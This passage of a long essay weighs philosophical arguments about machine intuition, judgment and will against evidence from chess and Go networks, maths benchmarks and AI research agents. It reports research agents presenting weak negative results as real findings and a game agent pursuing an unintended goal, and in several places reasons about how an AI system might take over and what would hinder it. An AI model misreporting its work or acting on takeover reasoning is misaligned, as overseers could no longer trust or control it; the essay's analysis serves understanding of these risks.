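*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) uses Dreyfus's premise to argue in favor of machines. Its example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who carves oxen with effortless skill. Nobody could list if-then rules for every angle of his wrist and every joint he meets. Robots that ran on such rules kept failing, and the breakthroughs came when engineers let robots learn by imitation and by trial and error. So skill may well be impossible to write down, as Dreyfus said, and a machine may still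 acquire it. This fits Turing's reply to the argument from informality, since a network runs on arithmetic but doesn't need a list of rules for what to do.

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, also has a method for picking out what is relevant. For each token, it computes a list of numbers representing the kind of information relevant to that token. It compares this list with one for every earlier token by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a score called a dot product. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. For example, in the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", suppose the scores at the word "big" are 3 for "trophy", 1 for "suitcase" and 0 for "fit", and ignore the other words. Raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total gives weights of about 84,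 11 and 4 per cent, so "trophy" has by far the most influence on what the model computes next. A real model repeats this process many times in many layers, without anyone writing rules for particular words.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests language models on the relevance problem with a written prompt. This makes the problem easier, because whoever writes the prompt has already chosen which facts to mention. An agent that has to find out which of 10,000 files is causing a fault faces more of the original difficulty, so its success would be better evidence that machines can solve the problem.

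The brothers also raised an objection about generalisation. A network must treat new cases like old ones of the same type, but there is more than one way to define a type. Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, yet 31 is also correct if the numbers count the regions you get by joining points on a circle with straight lines. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that when a network gives a surprising answer, one could say that it had been following a different definition all along. They suspected that a network would share the human sense of what is reasonable only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a body like ours.

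Language models weaken that conclusion, since they have picked up much of this sense from text written by people with needs and bodies. The worry behind it has held up better. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still run and jump skillfully, but it pursued a different goal from the one its designers intended. This example gives some reason to doubt that a foreign sense of relevance makes machines harmless.

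### What Dreyfus still found missing

By 2007, when Dreyfus published *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*, some researchers had taken his advice or arrived at it independently. Rodney Brooks had built robots that relied on their sensors instead of a detailed model of the world. Dreyfus objected that they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, so nothing new could come to matter to them. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of how rabbits recognize smells. In Freeman's recordings, the pattern of activity in the part of the brain that handles smell depended on what a smell meant to the animal, such as whether it signaled food, and learning a new smell altered the patterns for the old ones.

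Dreyfus thought that even a working model of such a brain would not be enough. To find the same things relevant as people do, a machine would also need a culture to grow up in and something like a human body, with its pleasures, pains and ways of moving. A machine that lacked these and still coped with everyday life as well as people do would prove him wrong. Language models have come a long way towards that in writing, but it is less clear how far robots have come in physical tasks. Hoffmann and Patni (2025) claim in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* that robots built on language and vision models are only weakly embodied and inherit some problems of rule-based AI. This limits household robots more than it limits a system that acts through computer networks and through the people it persuades or pays.

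Recent followers of Dreyfus have shifted the objection from what machines can do to whether anything has meaning for them. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning avoided the problems of rule-based AI, but argues that a transformer reduces relevance to closeness between lists of numbers, and so computes relevance without "caring" about it. (The biologist Johannes Jaeger ties relevance to being alive.) No performance could refute the paper's argument, because a machine that always picked out the right facts would still be using dot products to do it. For the same reason, the argument gives no reason to expect the machine to fail.

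*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) does connect the missing care to a failure. It argues that models hallucinate, or produce fluent falsehoods, because they are built to imitate how words relate to one another but have no stake in a world. This implies that better training won't get rid of hallucination, a prediction that tests can check. But a lower error rate would refute it only if the rate fell to about the level of careful people, who also make things up.

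### Deciding and choosing, reckoning and judging

Joseph Weizenbaum came to his doubts through ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding means calculating an answer from criteria and data, as when a bank's program refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below a set figure. Choosing takes judgment, for instance about whether income is the right criterion for a widow who has just sold a farm. Weizenbaum thought such judgment comes from living a human life.

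McCarthy once asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we could not tell a computer. Weizenbaum considered the question obscene. He granted that computers might deliver legal rulings, even some correct ones, but held that nobody should accept the basis on which they made them. This is a claim about what people ought to hand over to machines, so nothing a machine does could refute it. It also offers no reassurance about takeover, since Weizenbaum was warning against giving machines authority because he saw that people could do so.

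Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, draws a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation, at which computers already excel. Judgment, for Smith, is deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation, and in which the thinker takes responsibility for getting the world right. For example, a doctor might have a patient who looks very ill although every test result is normal. A system that only reckons works from the results, whereas a doctor with judgment knows that they may not reflect the patient's condition and cares whether they do.

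Smith argues that neither rule-based AI nor deep learning is leading to judgment, though he doesn't rule out that some machine could have it. To prove him wrong, one of these systems would have to notice when its picture of the world is mistaken and treat the mistake as important. AI agents already do some of this when they run a program, see it fail and revise their explanation of the fault. Smith could answer that an agent checks its work because checking earned high scores in training, and that it isn't committed to anything. If so, a test could show whether a machine catches its mistakes, but not whether it has any commitments.

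### Guessing at an explanation

Larson's argument about abduction is the easiest of these to test. In abduction, as the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it, you observe a surprising fact, see that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and conclude that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. For example, you find the pavement wet on a dry morning and guess that a street cleaner has been by. The inference isn't valid, since a burst pipe would explain the water equally well. The hard part is thinking of street cleaners and pipes in the first place, out of everything you know, which is the relevance problem again.

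In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson associates rule-based AI with deduction, which applies general rules to cases, and machine learning with induction, which infers a general pattern from many cases. He argues that no amount of either produces abduction, the inference from facts to a plausible explanation, and that nobody knows how to program it. He would be wrong if machines could produce good explanations that were not in their training data for the facts they were given. They now do this in everyday work. For example, a language model can often name the cause of an error message from software written after its training ended. Rare guesses that change a science, such as Kepler's idea that planets move in ellipses, are a higher standard, but Larson claimed that machines lacked even ordinary abduction.

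### Petrov's alarm

Discretion, which includes the judgment to set a rule aside, is difficult to study because people seldom record why they used it. Stanislav Petrov's case is an exception. He was the duty officer at a secret command centre near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported the launch of an American missile. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It soon reported four more missiles. Petrov's instructions were to go by the computer's readings, but he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) explains that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for a launch.

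Petrov attributed his decision to "a funny feeling in my gut" in an interview quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He also gave reasons. The main one, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) reports that his training had taught him to expect an all-out attack, and that he didn't fully trust a system that was still fairly new. He told the BBC that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, and that such a clean result made him suspicious. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because radar picks up missiles only well after launch.

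The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) disputes the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, at least three higher levels would have assessed it, and Soviet procedure was not to launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov's judgment was therefore one of several safeguards, some of which were written rules.

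Petrov's main reason for treating the alarm as false can also be written down, as arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, that only 1 attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and that the satellites falsely report a five-missile attack on 1 night in 1,000. In ten million such nights there would be about 10 real five-missile attacks and 10,000 false alarms, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the alarm is false. A computer could easily do this calculation, but nobody could measure the inputs, and Petrov himself put the odds at only 50-50.

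Soviet designers had recognized that the number of targets matters. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes alarm levels that distinguished a single target from a group and from a massive launch. The designers would have found it harder to foresee that a perfect score on the system's own checks might be a reason to doubt it. Programmers could add a rule for that now, but the next fault may look different.

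Learning from past alarms would not have helped, because every one of them had been false. A program that dismissed all alarms would have had a perfect record, but it would also have dismissed a real attack. Petrov drew on other knowledge, about military strategy and how new equipment fails. A language model has learned a great deal of such knowledge from text, but it has also learned Petrov's story, so a fair test of its discretion would need an unfamiliar emergency.

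Petrov's case fits Dreyfus's theory less well than it may seem. Petrov had never seen a real attack, so he could not have been an expert in recognising one. Dreyfus accepts that experts fall back on reasoning in unfamiliar situations, and Petrov's hunch seems to have been based at least partly on reasons he could state, although he stated them years later and may have tidied them up.

Discretion like Petrov's requires a readiness to act against instructions, as well as the ability to see reasons for doing so. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey, and he believed that any of them would have confirmed the attack. A machine with a readiness to disobey might catch a false alarm, but it might also disregard a rule its operators needed it to follow.

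## Intuition as trained recognition, and how machines perform

Herbert Simon thought a computer could copy an expert's intuition because he took intuition to be "nothing more and nothing less than recognition" (*What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, 1992). The paper describes a cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly, then adds that she has no rules for such things and just uses her intuition. On Simon's account, the situation gives her a cue, and the cue gives her access to information in her memory that contains the answer. We recognise a friend's face in the same way, without being able to list the features that would let a stranger pick the friend out of a crowd.

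This is a functionalist definition. If it is right, a machine that stores patterns and retrieves suitable responses to them has intuition rather than an imitation of it. Simon believed that programs of his day already qualified. They used "productions", if-then rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this disease", which programmers mostly wrote by hand. The definition also fits a network that learns its patterns from examples, because it doesn't require anyone to write the rules.

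### What a chess master sees in five seconds

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but not more of them. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for about five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then tried to set it up from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. The master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's memory was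 therefore better only for arrangements that occur in chess.

The players put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more. Chase and Simon took each burst to be a "chunk", a familiar group of pieces that the player remembers as one unit. People can hold only about five chunks in mind at once, but five chunks of four or five pieces each include most of the pieces on a chessboard. Chase and Simon estimated that a master learns to recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns.

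Three players are a very small sample, and later work corrected one of the findings. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments that used random boards. The strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them, all except Chase and Simon's own. The advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master, recalled about one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one. This fits the theory, because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them.

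These experiments measured memory for positions, not the ability to find good moves. To connect the two, Simon pointed out that a master who plays many weaker opponents at once has almost no time to calculate, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament. The games Julio Kaplan played while adding numbers fit Simon's theory and the Dreyfus brothers' theory equally well.

### When an intuition deserves trust

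Some experts have excellent intuition, while others are confident and wrong. Daniel Kahneman spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied the successes of people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of what mattered.

Klein found that fire commanders usually think of only one plan, imagine how it would go, and carry it out if it seems to work. Nurses caring for newborns could often detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. New nurses then learned these cues in a training programme.

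Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighting meets the first condition because a building usually shows signs of weakness before it collapses. Picking shares does not, because any public information about a company's prospects is already reflected in the price. A regular environment can still involve chance. In poker, a good bet can lose, but players who make good bets win more in the long run.

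Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, which seemed to prove him right. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked".

Where cues are weak, simple formulas often do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies and about as good in 65, and the experts were better in 8. In an earlier experiment, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula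 that weighted the test's 11 scales the way that clinician seemed to. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the weights consistently.

Goldberg's formulas replicated the performance of clinical judgment and improved on it, using only multiplication and addition. Yet nobody would say they had a clinician's feel for a patient. Matching an expert's results can therefore be quite easy, and it reveals little about how the expert gets them.

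### Practice and feedback for machines

The two conditions describe human learning, but they can be extended to machine learning. A chess program meets both better than any person can. The rules of chess never change, and every game has a definite result. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that one version of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself, trained on 44 million games. A human master needs about 10,000 hours of practice, which would amount to only 100,000 games even at ten games an hour.

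A language model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, and text is full of regularities. But the feedback depends on whether the model predicted what somebody wrote, not on whether that text was true. Training on people's ratings has a similar problem. If raters prefer confident answers, training makes the model more confident whether or not it is right, and the higher ratings then appear to confirm that it has improved. This resembles the typhoid doctor's situation. Feedback is much better in programming, where software can run tests, and in formal mathematics, where software can check each step of a proof.

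If this account of intuition extends to machines, their intuition should be best in games, programming and mathematics, and worst where results take years to arrive or are hard to interpret. It should also vary a good deal within a single system, as human expertise does. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts and poor at spotting fraud. Chess is an example in language models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that they still struggle at the game, and that none was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. Their training data includes a great deal of writing about chess, which is different from practice over millions of scored games.

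War is a harder case and closer to AI takeover. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines* that wars seldom provide a stable environment, repeated practice or clear feedback, so commanders can hardly develop reliable intuition about them. A commander killed by a mistake also learns nothing from it, whereas a military AI could survive its errors. Hill and Gerras conclude that planners should not assume human intuition has any built-in advantage. Kahneman and Klein, however, class war with poker as uncertain but regular.

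No person or machine has ever practised taking over the world. An AI system attempting it could draw on well-practised skills such as breaking into computers, but it would have had no feedback on how to combine them or on how billions of people would respond. This would make a sudden takeover difficult, though a gradual one would provide feedback along the way. The people resisting the AI system would also have had no previous practice.

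### How a trained network chooses a move

Traditional chess programs search through millions of positions by trying a move, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply, and so on. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play without searching.

They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to evaluate every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for a twentieth of a second per move and estimated the chance of winning after it. This gave about 15 billion examples. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. It chooses a move as follows:

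1. A program writes the position as a string of 77 symbols, which record where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and a few other facts. It adds one symbol for a legal move.
2. The string passes once through the network's 16 layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, using the parameters that training has set.
3. The network divides the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bands and gives a probability that the chance of winning lies in each one.
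4. The program averages the bands, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gave a probability of 0.3 to a band around 50 per cent and 0.7 to a band around 60 per cent, the move would score 57.
5. The program repeats this for every other legal move, of which there are usually about 30, and plays the one with the highest score.

The program never tries out the opponent's replies. It also can't just look up positions it has seen before, because nearly every game soon reaches a new one. The network solved 95 per cent of the researchers' 10,000 test puzzles, though only about 1 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in training. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site.

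Against other programs, however, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and, unlike people, don't resign in lost positions. The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it might start one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn, because it had no record of its earlier moves. The researchers therefore had Stockfish choose in such positions, so the system that played on Lichess got a little help from search.

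Other networks have since done as well or better without it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that gives a probability to every legal move in a single pass. The network won all five of its games against a strong amateur. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows a related network recognising a "fortress", a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. Programs that rely on calculation often misjudge fortresses because they can search many moves ahead without reaching a position that reveals the draw.

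A language model works similarly when it answers at once. Asked for the capital of Peru, it can assign nearly all the probability to "Lima" in a single pass. Long multiplication is harder in one pass, and models do better if they first write out intermediate steps, which become part of their input. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar division in people between fast, automatic judgments and slow, deliberate ones. Experts use both, as the fire commanders did when a plan came to mind and they checked it by imagining how it would work.

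### Moves and ideas that people had not taught

A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations can at best come close to Stockfish. Other systems have surpassed the examples they learned from. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, winning four games out of five. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone so far from where experts expected that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, but the move turned out to be excellent.

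Move 37, often cited as an example of machine intuition, came from a combination of methods. One of AlphaGo's networks, initially trained on human games, suggested moves, and another estimated who was winning. The program also searched ahead. According to its designers, it estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000. A system that had only imitated people would almost certainly have chosen something else. Search and further training through self-play led AlphaGo to the move.

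Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether people could learn what AlphaZero had discovered about chess (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; journal version 2025). They looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero that distinguished its preferred lines of play from inferior ones, and kept those that seemed both new to human chess and teachable. They then gave four top grandmasters positions illustrating these patterns. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four did better on further positions of the same kind.

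This resembles the work with the nurses, in which researchers also extracted cues that experts couldn't state and taught them to others. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, but the study is evidence that AlphaZero had learned something about chess that the best human players could recognise as good once they saw it.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games in 2026

Board games have fixed rules and clear winners, so success in them may not carry over to other fields. Mathematics is a better test because finding a proof often depends on a sense of which approach is promising. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored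 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut their number from 50 to 43, but the rise is too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have not had time to review the manuscripts. Even when a computer has checked a proof, people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is interesting.

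ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to measuring intelligence as the ability to cope with new situations. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal as they play. People can solve all of them. The foundation's results for 2026 show the best AI score rising from 0.5 per cent around the test's launch in March to 30 per cent in July (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) and 63 per cent in September (GPT-6 Astra). The September score was achieved with the foundation's standard harness, the program around the model, which treats every company's model alike. With a different harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, the same model scored 99.9 per cent, so the 37-point difference came from the harness.

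None of these results is a pure test of intuition, since the models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In Turing's terms, they combine intuition with ingenuity. But a model can't try every possible proof, just as a chess player can't try every line, so something in it must pick out the few approaches worth pursuing, the role Simon gave to recognition.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

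AlphaGo's successors are stronger than any human player, yet an amateur can beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the best Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to amateurs.

Its main method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then to surround the ring itself. KataGo did not treat the ring as in danger until it was too late to save it. A fairly experienced human player would have seen the threat. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. It also worked against other leading Go programs.

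KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this one, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Each defence stopped some of the known attacks, but none held up against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

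If KataGo had the human concept of a surrounded group, the group's shape should make no difference. The failure suggests that KataGo had learned patterns that usually give the same answer as the human concept but a different answer in rare positions. Millions of games of self-play hadn't exposed the problem because KataGo's opponent, a copy of itself, never set the trap.

People's intuitions have systematic flaws too. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half of students at universities such as Harvard and MIT give the wrong answer, and up to 90 per cent do elsewhere. So a blind spot alone doesn't show that a system lacks intuition, though KataGo's is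 much stranger than ours.

The Go attacks are encouraging for anyone resisting a hostile AI system, because they show that a system far stronger than its opponents can still have a weakness they can exploit. However, Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training against it for a very large number of games. People defending a power grid might have no copy of the attacking system to practise on, and might get only one attempt.

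### Research that its judges rejected

Besides proving stated theorems, researchers have to decide which evidence would answer a question, when they have enough of it and when to give up on an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities by giving an AI agent the questions from two AI research papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to produce a paper good enough for such a conference, with $3,000 to run the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

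The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The records of the agents' work suggest why. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They regularly asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

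Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence is still limited to two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Human judgment of research is also unreliable. When the same conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But such disagreements mainly concern borderline papers, and the reviewers here were confident that the AI's papers were not borderline. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

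This pattern is roughly what Kahneman and Klein's conditions predict. An agent can find out in seconds whether its code runs, so training can give it a lot of practice at writing code. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and even then experts may disagree.

### Matching results, sharing a process and having the capacity

The evidence indicates that machines match or surpass the results of human intuition in chess and ordinary games of Go, and increasingly in mathematics where software can check the answers. The general claim that no machine can do what intuition does is therefore false if it is about performance. A sceptic who argues that AI lacks the ability to take over has to name particular judgments that machines still can't make. Knowing when a plan has failed is a good candidate, and a long campaign to take control would require it many times.

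The evidence is mixed on whether machines get these results by a process like ours. A chess master and a chess network both respond quickly to learned patterns, and the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could learn some of the machine's patterns. But the network needs far more practice, and KataGo's failures are unlike a human expert's. At least one chess network also seems to do some calculation, as well as recognition, in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined a Leela network in positions with one clearly best line of play. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy, and interfering with the activity linked to future moves often spoiled its choice of move. How far this process resembles a master's quick judgement is unknown. Any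 difference would be weak support for scepticism, though, since a machine might not need a human process to do the same work.

Whether machines have the same kind of intuition as humans depends mostly on what intuition is. If Simon was right that intuition is only recognition, a good chess network has it. Dreyfus would have replied that an expert also has to care how things turn out, and no chess result can settle that disagreement.

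Test results are relevant to the further claim that a machine that cares about nothing will never be more than competent. Chess networks are evidence against it, unless one believes that they care about winning. The research agents are better evidence for it, because they stopped work early on papers that had failed the agents' own reviews, even with time and money left, as someone indifferent to the outcome might. But this may be because their training consisted largely of shorter tasks with clear endings. If so, training on longer projects should fix the problem, whether or not the machine comes to care about anything.

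## Arguments that machines cannot have a will

A chess network can beat grandmasters without, as far as anyone can tell, wanting to win. Some people who deny the risk of takeover argue that a machine will stay harmless however good its judgment becomes, because it wants nothing. Sceptics have four main reasons for thinking that no machine could form an intention of its own: nothing means anything to it, it isn't alive, its goals belong to the people who built it, and it has no soul.

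### The Chinese room

Someone who intends to close a door must have a thought that is about the door. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", and beliefs and fears have it too. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of Chinese writing. He finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the response listed for them and passes it back. The slips are questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

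The argument behind the story has three premises: programs handle symbols purely by their form (syntax), minds have thoughts with meaning (semantics), and syntax alone is not enough for semantics. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for having a mind or intentions. He considered the brain a machine, however, and allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers might think too. His argument therefore applies to today's AI systems, but not to every possible machine.

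Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the program lacks intrinsic intentionality, and explains the term with two examples. When a woman sees a dog and thinks, "There is a dog in the yard," her thought has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Its intentionality is derived from its designers and users. If a language model is like the thermometer, its output "I intend to leave" expresses an intention only because readers interpret it that way.

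Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But if someone asked him in Chinese where he was born, the rules might produce the answer "Shanghai", while in English he would say "Denver". There seem to be two sets of beliefs in one head, so his failure to understand Chinese may tell us nothing about the other set.

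The story also makes the program look much simpler than it would be. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one operation a second without rest would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Our sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes from picturing a man with a book, and it may not be reliable for a process this large.

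### Whether words can get their meaning from other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated Searle's worry as a problem engineers could work on. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes this symbol grounding problem as the question of how symbols could mean something to the system itself, without depending on outside interpreters for their meaning.

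*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out three replies on behalf of language models. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and a model can learn from text how such words relate to others. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because their community has passed his name down. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference too. Ellie Pavlick wants researchers to look inside the models for the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Experts disagree. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

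*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the second reply. It argues that a speaker needs at least an implicit intention to refer or communicate, and that language models can't have one. This can't help to show that machines have no will, because it uses their lack of intentions as a premise to conclude that their words lack meaning. Searle argues from the lack of meaning to the lack of intentions, so anyone who relied on both arguments would be arguing in a circle.

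Showing that a language model's words have meaning would not show that the model has a will, since a road sign means "stop" without having any intentions. Jumbly Grindrod uses Ruth Millikan's theory that words get their meaning from their function to argue that a model's words are about things. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this leaves open whether the model intends anything by them.

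AI agents are a harder case for Searle than chatbots. An agent can run a command that deletes a file, check the folder and find the file gone, so its word for the file is connected to an actual file, not only to other words. Searle considered a similar case, in which the program controls a robot with a camera, and answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the Chinese room. If he is right that no set of connections between symbols and things could give the symbols meaning, an agent's actions can't show that it means anything by its words.

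### Sampling and authorship

Keshet applies the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality to language models. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", meaning that an agent's actions express commitments it can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
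3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on transformers lack both capacities, and so lack free will in this sense.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the fourth premise by describing how a sampling program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "stay" a probability of 60 per cent after the words "Tonight I will", "leave" 20, "wait" 15 and "sing" 5. The table shows how often five common sampling methods would pick each word.

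| Method | What the sampling program does | stay | leave | wait | sing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Draws by the model's own probabilities | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most probable token | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | Squares each probability, then rescales | 85% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | Keeps only the two most probable tokens | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
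| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | Keeps the fewest top tokens that together exceed 90% | 63% | 21% | 16% | 0% |

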